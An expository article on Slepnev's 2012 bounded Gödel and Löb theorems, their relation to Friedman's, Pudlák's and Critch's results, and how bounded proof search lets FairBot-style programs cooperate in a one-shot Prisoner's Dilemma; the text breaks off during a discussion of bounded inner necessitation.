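# Vladimir Slepnev's bounded Gödel and Löb theorems and cooperation between proof-searching programs

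## Provability, Löb's theorem and programs that read each other's code

In June 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it on the discussion site LessWrong, sketched versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The classical theorems concern what a formal system can prove with proofs of any length. Critch (2016) later published a theorem with a parameter, also about proofs of limited length, in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

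The interest in limiting proof search comes from game theory. Suppose that two programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that each can read the other's source code before it moves. A program can look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one. Löb's theorem implies that two such programs cooperate if their search is unlimited. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and the classical theorem does not cover that case.

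### What a formal system can prove about itself

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication, the step from one whole number to the next, and induction. Below, T is any formal system at least as strong as PA, and T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ.

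The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Counting lines would be misleading because, as Critch points out, a three-line proof may have a first line too long for any physical computer to hold. Traditional PA writes the number 5 as a zero with five successor marks, so a proof about a program with a budget of k symbols would exceed k symbols just by writing out k. Critch therefore assumes binary numerals, in which 10^100 takes 333 digits, and lets a proof introduce abbreviations.

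The sentences of T are about numbers, but some of them also express facts about T's own proofs. Gödel's coding gives every formula and every proof a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes in detail. Since checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the formula that the second codes. The notation □φ stands for the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ", and □_k φ for "some number codes a proof of φ with at most k symbols". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes T ⊢ φ, which is our assertion from outside T that a proof exists, from □φ, which is a sentence of arithmetic and can appear as a line in a proof in T.

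The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives what follows from three facts about □:

1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. The second holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ. The third is proved by carrying out the argument for the first inside T, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

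Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A system is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥. The proof uses a sentence G for which T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence for any property that arithmetic can express. From G → ¬□G, facts 1 and 2 give T ⊢ □G → □¬□G. Fact 3 gives T ⊢ □G → □□G. Together these yield T ⊢ □G → □⊥, and so T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If T proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove ¬□G, hence G, and hence □G by fact 1. T would then prove both □G and ¬□G, so it would be inconsistent.

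An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if T proves that it has no proof of some sentence φ, it also proves its own consistency. A consistent T cannot do this, so it never proves a sentence of the form ¬□φ. This matters when programs wait for proofs about each other.

A system is *sound* if it proves only true sentences, which is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it gives a system that is consistent but not sound. The new system is consistent because otherwise PA would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency. It is not sound because it proves the added axiom, which is false.

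### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's sentence: a sentence H that is provably equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. Does T prove H? Martin Löb answered in 1955 that it does, and his answer covers far more than Henkin's sentence:

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. This is surprising because everything that PA proves is true, so the sentence is true for every φ. Critch illustrates the theorem with a famous conjecture, which he asks the reader to imagine is false. If T could prove "if the conjecture is provable, then it is true", T would also prove the conjecture, and T would be unsound.

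A short derivation gets Löb's theorem out of Gödel's. The LessWrong post *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* follows the same route, which in full runs as follows:

1. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T ⊢ ¬φ → ¬□φ.
2. Let T′ be the system T with ¬φ as an additional axiom. T′ proves ¬□φ, where □ still refers to proofs in T.
3. T′ is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, for that is how proof by contradiction works. This equivalence is elementary enough for T′ to prove it. So from "T does not prove φ", T′ can infer "T′ is consistent".
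4. T′ has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
5. Adding ¬φ to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T ⊢ φ.

Logicians usually credit this argument to Saul Kripke. Koskensilta (2012) collects the testimony in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*. George Boolos thought Kripke may have been the first to see it, and Craig Smoryński reports that Kripke found it in 1967 and showed it to people at a set theory meeting in Los Angeles. Torkel Franzén instead credits Georg Kreisel. Deriving Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Löb's theorem takes only one substitution. With ⊥ for φ, Löb's theorem states that if T proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is ¬□⊥, then T proves a contradiction.

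The usual direct proof of Löb's theorem starts, without appealing to consistency, from a sentence ψ for which T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Facts 1 and 2 give T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), and fact 3 lets us drop □□ψ, leaving T ⊢ □ψ → □φ. With the premise □φ → φ this becomes T ⊢ □ψ → φ. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, it follows that T ⊢ ψ. Fact 1 then gives T ⊢ □ψ, and so T ⊢ φ. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares this with the old paradox that starts from "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The proof uses provability where the paradox uses truth.

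### A game between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch uses these payoffs, with player 1's first in each pair:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Player 1 defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player one unit more than cooperating (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0) and lowers the other player's payoff by two. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, but a one-shot game has no later round in which to reward it.

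In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that may read the other player's program before it picks a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example uses John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The program compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. (A program can refer to its own text by a standard trick called a quine.) If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. So the pair is a program equilibrium, and it yields mutual cooperation in a single round.

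In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues trace the copy-checking program to earlier papers by Howard and McAfee, and name it CliqueBot. They call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

But the cooperation is fragile. If a comment is added to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. A list of approved opponents would help a little, but it would have to be written in advance, and the program could never determine for itself that an unlisted opponent was worth cooperating with. The programs also can't simply run each other to see what they do, because each simulation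 would start another without end. Levine describes a way to avoid this endless loop, in which each program occasionally acts without simulating. The line of work that led to Slepnev's theorems replaced simulation with proof.

### FairBot, with and without a limit

*FairBot* cooperates with an opponent if T proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. It responds to the opponent's behavior, however the opponent's code is written. If T is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because a proof that the opponent cooperates guarantees that it does. Consistency alone would not be enough. Suppose T is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and the opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and otherwise defects. T then proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects.

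Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so mutual defection, with no proof for either to find, might also seem to fit the definition. Barasz and colleagues give two proofs of mutual cooperation and credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The shorter proof takes φ to be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From the definition of FairBot, T proves that if φ has a proof, FairBot cooperates; in symbols, T ⊢ □φ → φ. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so T ⊢ φ, which means that the proof each copy searches for exists.

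This version leans on the accident that the two programs are the same. The longer proof does without it. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Then:

1. T ⊢ □A → B and T ⊢ □B → A, from the two programs' definitions.
2. Hence T ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. T ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
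4. Hence T ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ A ∧ B.

The two texts need not match, and the programs may search for proofs in different formal systems, within limits that Barasz and colleagues specify. The tie between cooperation and defection breaks because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. Since T never proves that a sentence lacks a proof, it cannot prove that FairBot defects, even against an opponent that always defects, and so it cannot prove mutual defection.

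No one could run this FairBot, however, because no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof, and a search with no limit would go on forever against an opponent that defects. Slepnev's first version did limit the search. In the LessWrong post *AI cooperation in practice*, he considered two programs that check all proofs up to a size of 3^^^^3, a number much too large to write out in digits, and that cooperate if they find a proof that both return the same value. Barasz and colleagues dropped the limit because proofs about real algorithms get untidy. They remarked that logicians know bounded variants of Löb's theorem well and that a large enough limit should give the same results. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch wrote that his biggest complaint about their paper was that its "agents" are not algorithms.

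*Bounded FairBot*, or FairBot_k, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It always halts. Against a program that cooperates unconditionally it cooperates as soon as k leaves room for the very short proof required, and if k is too small for any proof at all, it defects against everyone. Now let φ be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". By inspecting the code, T can prove

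□_k φ → φ,

in words, "if φ has a *short* proof, then φ". Löb's theorem asks for □φ → φ, and that is a stronger sentence, because it also covers the case where φ has a proof but only a long one. If the shortest proof of φ had k + 1 symbols, both searches would come up empty, both programs would defect, and φ would be false. A sound T contains no such proof. But T cannot take its own soundness as a premise, so it has no way to rule the case out.

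T proves □_k φ → φ for every particular k and every sentence φ, true or false. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, T proves φ and hence the implication. If it has none, T can check the finitely many texts up to that length, confirm that none is a proof of φ, and so refute □_k φ. Simply replacing □ with □_k in Löb's theorem would therefore give the absurd result that T proves everything. FairBot_k differs in how short the proof of the implication is. Checking all the texts takes vastly more than k symbols, whereas a proof from the program's code needs little more than the symbols to write k down. A bounded version of Löb's theorem has to take into account the length of its premise's proof.

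Even then, two bounded FairBots need a proof of their cooperation that fits within the k symbols they search, and each step of the Löbian argument makes that proof longer. A commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* raised the possibility that the argument always needs a proof longer than the limit, however high the limit is set. If so, the cooperation would depend on an unbounded search.

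## Slepnev's two theorems of 2012 and their proofs

In 2010 Slepnev had only a rough answer to this worry. Replying to comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, he argued that the proof's length grows with the number of symbols needed to define the search limit, not with the size of the limit. His proof at the time followed the steps of Löb's original argument and was complicated. He wrote the 2012 post as groundwork for a simpler version, which uses Kripke's derivation of Löb's theorem from Gödel's.

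### The two statements

Let T ⊢_n φ mean that T proves φ in at most n symbols. Let Con(m) be the sentence "T does not prove a contradiction in at most m symbols", which is ¬□_m ⊥. A theory is *effectively generated* if some program can list its theorems, and a function f is *total computable* if some program computes f(n) for every whole number n.

**Bounded Gödel theorem.** There is a total computable function f such that, for every effectively generated theory T that includes PA and every n, if T ⊢_n Con(f(n)), then T is inconsistent.

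**Bounded Löb theorem.** There is a total computable function f such that, for every such T, every sentence φ and every n, if T ⊢_n □_{f(n)} φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Slepnev writes S for the sentence φ. The first theorem says that a theory T is inconsistent if it has a short proof that every proof of a contradiction in T is long. The second says that φ is provable in T if T has a short proof that φ is true if it has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.

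Both theorems depend on the restriction to short proofs. A consistent T proves Con(m) for every particular m by checking all texts of up to m symbols, but the number of these texts is exponential in m, as Freund and Pakhomov note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). The bounded Gödel theorem rules out only proofs of Con(f(n)) that fit into n symbols, where f(n) is far larger than n.

### A program that does the opposite of what it finds

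Slepnev first sets aside every theory whose description takes more than n symbols. The sentence Con(f(n)) mentions T, so such a theory can't have an n-symbol proof of it. He then chooses g(n) much larger than n, and f(n) much larger than exp(g(n)).

For a given n, let R be a program that goes through all proofs in T of up to g(n) symbols and looks for a proof about its own output:

- If R finds a proof that R prints something, it halts without printing.
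- If R finds a proof that R prints nothing, it prints something and halts.
- If R finds neither, it halts without printing.

The device goes back to the logician J. Barkley Rosser, and Slepnev took it from Ron Maimon. Now suppose that T ⊢_n Con(f(n)). The proof that T is inconsistent runs as follows:

1. If R finds a proof of a sentence about its output, R then makes that sentence false.
2. R checks about exp(g(n)) texts, and checking one text takes less than exponential time. So T can trace R's whole run, and thereby prove what R really does, in about exp(g(n)) symbols. Together with the proof that R found, this makes a contradiction in T of fewer than f(n) symbols.
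3. T can prove that steps 1 and 2 are correct, and this takes few symbols. By assumption T also has an n-symbol proof that it has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols. So T proves, in slightly more than n symbols, that R finds no proof.
4. If R finds no proof, it prints nothing. So T proves, again in slightly more than n symbols, that R prints nothing.
5. Since g(n) is much larger than n, the proof in step 4 is among those that R checks. R finds it, or finds another proof before it. In both cases step 2 gives a contradiction in T.

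The gap between n and g(n) must cover the extra symbols in steps 3 and 4, whose number Slepnev estimated as a constant or at most a multiple of n. Rosser's two-sided search is convenient but unnecessary here, because the same argument works if R searches only for a proof that it prints nothing.

Step 2 assumes that a program can check proofs in T quickly. The theorem as stated also allows theories whose axioms take extremely long to recognize, and for those the estimate exp(g(n)) fails. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, avoids this problem by considering only theories whose axioms a program can recognize in polynomial time, meaning in fewer steps than some fixed power of the length of the text. PA is such a theory, so the gap does not affect the programs Slepnev had in mind.

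### From the bounded Gödel theorem to the bounded Löb theorem

Suppose that T ⊢_n □_{f(n)} φ → φ. Then T proves ¬φ → ¬□_{f(n)} φ in about n symbols. Let T′ be T with ¬φ as an added axiom. Then T′ proves, in about n symbols, that T has no proof of φ with at most f(n) symbols.

A contradiction in T′ is easy to turn into a proof of φ in T that is only moderately longer. T′ can therefore prove that it has no contradiction of up to nearly f(n) symbols. By the bounded Gödel theorem, T′ is inconsistent, and so T ⊢ φ.

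Slepnev does not track the small changes to n and f(n) in the proof. They don't affect the result, because the bounded Löb theorem requires only some computable f, which can be somewhat larger than the function in the bounded Gödel theorem.

The ordinary theorems follow from the bounded ones. Suppose T proves in m symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction of any length. Then T can prove Con(f(n)) for any particular n by substitution, which adds a fixed number of symbols plus about log n symbols to write down n. For large enough n the total is below n, so T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second theorem. Löb's theorem follows in the same way. If T proves □φ → φ in m symbols, it proves the weaker sentence □_{f(n)} φ → φ in about m + log n symbols, and the bounded theorem applies once n is large enough.

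### Objections from readers

Slepnev posted the proofs so that readers could look for errors, and they raised several questions. One reader asked whether the argument needs T to be sound. An early draft said that R falsifies any statement it finds a proof of, and inferred that R finds no proofs. Slepnev agreed that this inference needs soundness and deleted it, since the proof never used it. The remaining argument needs only the consistency of T. R's run is a finite computation, so T can prove its true outcome, and a false theorem about R's output would contradict that result.

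A related objection was to Slepnev's wording of Con(f(n)) as "T can't prove a falsehood in f(n) symbols". A reader pointed out that a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, and that arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Slepnev answered that by a falsehood he meant 0 = 1, the sentence logicians usually use when they write consistency as a formula.

Another reader asked how, in step 3, T can establish the result of a simulation that takes exp(g(n)) symbols if the argument is only slightly longer than n. Slepnev answered that T only has to prove that a proof by simulation exists, that its length stays below a certain bound, and that it contradicts whatever R found. T can prove all of this from R's code without writing the simulation out, much as one can prove that a loop halts after 2^1000 rounds without running it.

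One reader argued that the theorem's premise can never hold, because writing f(n) as a numeral takes about log f(n) symbols, which is far more than n, so no n-symbol proof could mention f(n). But a proof in T can refer to f(n) without writing out the numeral. Since f is computable, it has a definition of some fixed length, and this definition and the numeral for n together specify f(n). For example, 2^(2^1000) is written with ten symbols, although the number has more than 2^1000 binary digits.

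Other comments discussed how to lower f. One reader suggested having R check only texts that begin with the given n-symbol proof of Con(f(n)). This leaves far fewer candidates, and the reader estimated that an f(n) somewhat above n² would be enough. If R checks a single well-chosen text, f(n) might only need to be well above n. Slepnev thought that something like this was the way to get smaller bounds, but kept the exponential one for simplicity.

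The length of the resulting proof of φ matters most for cooperation. The bounded Löb theorem states only that T proves φ, but two bounded FairBots with search limit k = f(n) will defect unless there is a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Slepnev estimated that the proof has about g(n) symbols, which is roughly proportional to n. He argued that since R finds some proof of at most g(n) symbols, T′ can prove that R finds one by exhibiting it, which takes only slightly more symbols than the proof itself. But T′ has already proved that R finds none, so this gives a contradiction. Deriving the contradiction this way is much shorter than fully simulating R, and the derivation turns into a proof of φ in T of similar length.

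If the estimate is right, the search limit is far larger than the proof requires, so the worry that the proof always outgrows the limit is unfounded. But the estimate depends on T being able to verify a given proof without using many more symbols than the proof contains, which Slepnev did not show.

In 2010 Slepnev guessed that two such programs would need a proof of about 10,000 symbols, so a blind search would try some 2^10000 texts. Another commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* guessed that a home computer could search for proofs of up to about 50 symbols, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. Slepnev replied that a program could try cleverer methods before the full search. Its opponent would only have to prove that the program either cooperates because of these methods or goes on to the full search, not that the methods work.

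### The same theorem from Gödel's sentence

A follow-up post on LessWrong rebuilt the Gödel half with the diagonal lemma in place of the program R. Its main tool is a function E with the following property: if T proves φ in at most n symbols, then T proves □_n φ in at most E(n) symbols. Later work calls E the *proof expansion function*. (The post itself writes g, which has nothing to do with Slepnev's g.) The argument has five steps:

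1. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula G(j) for which T ⊢ G(j) ↔ ¬□_j G(j). It expresses that G(j) has no proof of at most j symbols.
2. Suppose that G(j) does have such a proof. Adding the equivalence from step 1 gives a proof of ¬□_j G(j), only a few symbols longer. Verifying the proof inside T gives a proof of □_j G(j) of at most E(j) symbols. The two make a contradiction of about E(j) + j symbols. T can prove all of this with j as a variable, so the length of this argument doesn't depend on n.
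3. Putting n for j costs about log n symbols. T has now proved that if □_n G(n) holds, T has a contradiction of about E(n) + n symbols.
4. Assume that T also has a proof, of about n − 2 log n symbols, that it has no contradiction of that length. Then T proves ¬□_n G(n), and hence G(n), in at most n symbols.
5. By the property of E, T now proves □_n G(n) as well, so T is inconsistent.

This replaces simulating R with verifying one proof, and reduces f(n) from more than exp(g(n)) to about E(n) + n. The post's guess is that E(n) is at most quadratic in n, and perhaps proportional to n log n or to n. If a line in a proof may refer back to any earlier line, a checker has to search for that line. Allowing references only to neighboring lines makes checking faster, but it makes proofs longer because they have to repeat material.

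The post ends with four assumptions that still needed rigorous proof. Counting the symbols of a coded proof must be a primitive recursive operation, roughly one that a program can perform with loops whose length it fixes in advance. The diagonal lemma must work with the additional variable j. The post's unusual definition of a proof, which relies heavily on parentheses, must not cause problems. Finally, a computable E must exist, and T must be able to prove that E has the required property. The proofs depend most on this last assumption, which reappears in Critch's theorem as *bounded inner necessitation*.

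### What Friedman and Pudlák had already proved

A commenter on the follow-up post doubted that the results were new, and another found a 1986 paper by the logician Pavel Pudlák that contains nearly the same theorem. Pudlák built on unpublished work that Harvey Friedman wrote up at Ohio State University in 1979. Both showed that if T is consistent, there is some ε > 0 such that every proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols.

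The proof follows Gödel's argument and resembles the one in the follow-up post. Friedman's *Goedel's Second* (2017) gives a short version and explains where the exponent comes from. In 1979 Friedman assumed that verifying an n-symbol proof inside T takes about n² symbols, so E(n) = n². The original argument used this step twice, which gave the bound n^(1/4), and the newer version uses it once, which gives n^(1/2). Friedman now believes that E(n) is much closer to n than to n², with perhaps a logarithmic factor that depends on the details of the formal system.

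*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) proves what the follow-up post had to assume about the size of E. When φ has a proof of at most n symbols, a suitable formalization of this fact has a proof whose length is polynomial in n. The best lower bound Pudlák reports is a constant times n/(log n)², for a logic with one additional rule for naming an object once its existence has been proved.

In Slepnev's terms, a lower bound of n^ε lets f(n) be a fixed power of n, slightly above n^(1/ε). With Friedman's exponent of 1/2, for example, n symbols are not enough to prove Con(f(n)) once f(n) is somewhat larger than n². Slepnev's exponential is therefore much larger than necessary.

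Pudlák also found upper bounds, which limit how far f can be lowered. T can prove in polynomially many symbols that no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1, whereas checking all texts one by one would take exponentially many. No formula in a short proof can be very complex, and T can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all of its sentences. T then proves that the axioms up to that complexity are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so no proof of at most n symbols can end in 0 = 1.

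This works for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of objects as single objects. Pudlák extended it to PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which have infinitely many axioms that follow a few patterns. For the theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák gives a better bound, a constant C times n. A consistent theory of this kind proves Con(n/C) in n symbols, so the bounded Gödel theorem fails for it if f(n) is as small as n/C. In the logic with the additional rule, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by a factor of about (log n)².

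The polynomial bound covers proofs in T about T itself. Pudlák conjectured that it fails for proofs in T about stronger theories, for example proofs that T plus the axiom "T is consistent" has no contradiction of at most n symbols. Freund and Pakhomov point out that a proof of this conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP. They show that PA does have polynomial proofs of this kind for one natural theory stronger than PA but weaker than PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

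Slepnev's theorem therefore gives a weaker bound on proofs of Con(n) than results that were more than 25 years old. The post adds the step to Löb's theorem, which neither Friedman nor Pudlák needed for their question. A reader of the follow-up post called this step a simple corollary of Pudlák's theorem. That is correct for one fixed sentence φ, because one can apply Pudlák's bound to T with ¬φ as an additional axiom. But Pudlák's ε may depend on the theory. For two bounded FairBots, φ is the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", so both φ and the theory with ¬φ change whenever k does. Slepnev's theorems use a single function f for all theories and sentences, and the application to programs needs a bound of that kind.

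## Critch's theorem with a parameter, and the assumption it rests on

Slepnev's function f works for every sentence, including sentences that mention the search limit k. But an exponential f is too large for most values of k, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Let φ again be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". Suppose f(n) = 2^(2n), and a proof of □_k φ → φ from the program's code takes 1,000 symbols plus the symbols that name k. FairBot_k checks every proof of up to k symbols, so the bounded Löb theorem applies if f(n) is at most k.

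- The number k = 2^10,000 has a name of about ten symbols. So n is about 1,010 and f(n) is about 2^2,020, which is far below k. The theorem applies.
- Now let k be a number of 10,000 binary digits with no pattern, so that it has no shorter name than its digits. Then n is 11,000 and f(n) is 2^22,000, but k is less than 2^10,000. The theorem does not apply.

In the first case T proves φ, though the proof may be long. As with R, a consistent T proves nothing false about a finite computation, so the programs do cooperate. A proof of at most k symbols therefore exists.

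Choosing a larger k doesn't help in the second case, because for a patternless k, f(n) is about 2^2,000 times k², which always exceeds k. Most numbers are patternless. A polynomial f works in both cases. If f(n) = n², for example, its value is about a million in the first case and 121 million in the second. The follow-up post's smaller bound would therefore be enough if E is polynomial.

### One proof for all search limits

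Critch treats k as a variable inside T. The theorem's premise is a single sentence that begins with "for all k", so its proof has a fixed length. Applying the premise to a particular k adds only about log k symbols to the proof.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. If T ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)), then there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k).

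"Grows faster" means that f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c log k). Here f depends on k, whereas Slepnev's f depends on the length of the premise's proof.

For two bounded FairBots, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and f(k) is k. T proves from the program's code that □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k. So if E(c log k) grows more slowly than k, the two programs cooperate for every k above k̂, whether or not k has a pattern. Every polynomial E meets this condition, because any power of log k eventually falls below k. An exponential E such as E(n) = 2^n does not, because E(c log k) is then k^c.

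Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot_k does against itself when k is very large, such as 10^100. At first, all of them either expected both searches to end without a proof and the programs to defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because that would be better for them.

### The proof

The proof follows the direct proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of the number of symbols. It uses four properties of □_k:

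1. *Bounded necessitation.* If T proves φ in at most k symbols, then T proves □_k φ in at most E(k) symbols.
2. *Implication distribution.* For some constant c, T ⊢ □_a(φ → χ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b+c} χ).
3. *Bounded inner necessitation.* T ⊢ □_k φ → □_{E(k)} □_k φ.
4. *Quantifier distribution.* If T proves ∀k φ(k) in N symbols, then T proves that φ(k) has a proof of at most C + 2N + log k symbols for every k, where C is a constant.

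Properties 1 to 3 are bounded versions of the three facts about □ from which Löb's theorem follows. The constants in properties 2 and 4 rely on abbreviations. For property 4, one takes the proof of ∀k φ(k), introduces a short name for φ, and adds a last line that applies φ to the particular number, so that the number is written out only once.

The follow-up post had assumed that the diagonal lemma works with an additional variable, and Critch proves this. For every formula G(x, k) there is a formula ψ(k) such that T ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, k)), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. The proof uses the function e that turns the code of a formula θ(x, k) into the code of θ(⌜θ⌝, k), which is θ with its own code in place of x. Let β(x, k) be G(e(x), k), and let ψ(k) be β(⌜β⌝, k). Then ψ(k) is equivalent to G(e(⌜β⌝), k), which is equivalent to G(⌜ψ⌝, k) because e(⌜β⌝) is the code of ψ.

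Next, Critch chooses two functions between log k and f(k). The first, g(k), grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The second, h(k), lies between E(g(k)) and f(k). For example, if E(n) = n² and f(k) = k, then g(k) = (log k)² and h(k) = √k work, since E(g(k)) is only (log k)^4.

The diagonal lemma now supplies a formula ψ(k) for which

T ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k))).

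The rest of the argument takes place inside T, with k as a variable:

1. The equivalence has a proof of fixed length. By properties 1 and 4, its instance for each k has a proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of log k.
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and that □_{g(k)} ψ(k) has one of at most h(k) symbols. By property 2, these proofs and the one from step 1 combine into a proof of p(k). It has about g(k) + h(k) symbols plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) once k is large enough. The premise of the theorem then gives p(k).
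3. By property 3, the second assumption in step 2 follows from the first, because E(g(k)) is less than h(k) once k is large enough. So T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k) for all k above some number k₂.
4. This implication is equivalent to ψ(k). So T ⊢ ∀k > k₂ ψ(k). Let N be the number of symbols in the proof up to this point. N does not depend on k.
5. By properties 1 and 4, T proves that ψ(k) has a proof of at most C + 2N + log k symbols for every k above k₂. This is less than g(k) for every k above some k̂. So T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k) for all these k, and step 3 gives p(k).

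The complete proof of ∀k > k̂ p(k) also has a fixed length, so a proof of p(k) for one value of k needs a constant number of symbols plus about log k more. Since k grows much faster than log k, the proof of cooperation does not always outgrow the search limit. The commenter had feared in 2010 that it would.

### What connects the theorem to the 2012 post

Slepnev's proof takes a different route, but the two lines of work had some documented contact. When Barasz and colleagues announced their paper on LessWrong in 2013, they credited FairBot to Slepnev's 2010 post, used a bounded version of Löb's theorem to explain why FairBot cooperates with itself, and listed the 2012 post as further reading.

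In the acknowledgments, Critch writes that Paul Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced the decision to look for one. Christiano co-wrote the paper announced in 2013. In the comments on the 2012 post, Slepnev had mentioned an email in which Christiano described an explicit Löbian construction.

In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch also mentions earlier bounded results, namely Pudlák's work and some unnamed LessWrong posts "in a similar vein". Critch explains that these results did not quite apply because the programs often refer to the length of the proofs about them, and adds that otherwise citing Pudlák would probably have been enough for a fairly quick proof.

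The 2016 preprint cites 18 works. The version in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), cites 11. Both cite Pudlák but not Slepnev. Critch may well have read the 2012 post, but neither version shows that the theorem came from it.

### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem may be true but doubted that it applies to real programs. The doubt concerns *non-standard models* of PA, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain additional elements larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such an element can code a "proof" with infinitely many lines, which still satisfies the arithmetical formula for being a proof. No first-order axioms can exclude these models.

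Stevens imagines a program that reasons within such a model and reads "there is a number k̂" as a statement about the model's elements. Then k̂ might be non-standard, and the theorem would apply only to search limits larger than every ordinary number. A real FairBot would run out of time before it found the proof.

The theorem asserts, outside T, that there is an ordinary number k̂ for which T has a proof of a certain sentence. That proof is an ordinary finite text containing the numeral for k̂, and a few more lines turn it into a proof of p(k) for any larger k. FairBot_k searches through finite texts on a computer, so T's models don't affect the search.

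The objection would be correct if the theorem showed only that T proves ∃k̂ ∀k > k̂ p(k). A consistent but unsound T can prove such a sentence even if p(k) is false for every ordinary number k. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves it when p(k) is "some number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in PA".

### Bounded inner necessitation and its proof in Lean

The proof above uses a function E with properties 1 and 3, but Critch does not prove that such a function exists. The preprint defines E as a computable function large enough to have both properties and estimates its size. Known codings of sequences and formulas have length proportional to what they encode. If each line of a proof records which earlier lines it uses, a checker only has to compare strings, which takes time proportional to their length. Critch therefore expected E to be linear for practical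 theorem provers.

To prove property 1, one can take an actual proof and write out its verification in T. Property 3 is harder to prove because T itself has to prove that every proof of k symbols has a verification of at most E(k) symbols.

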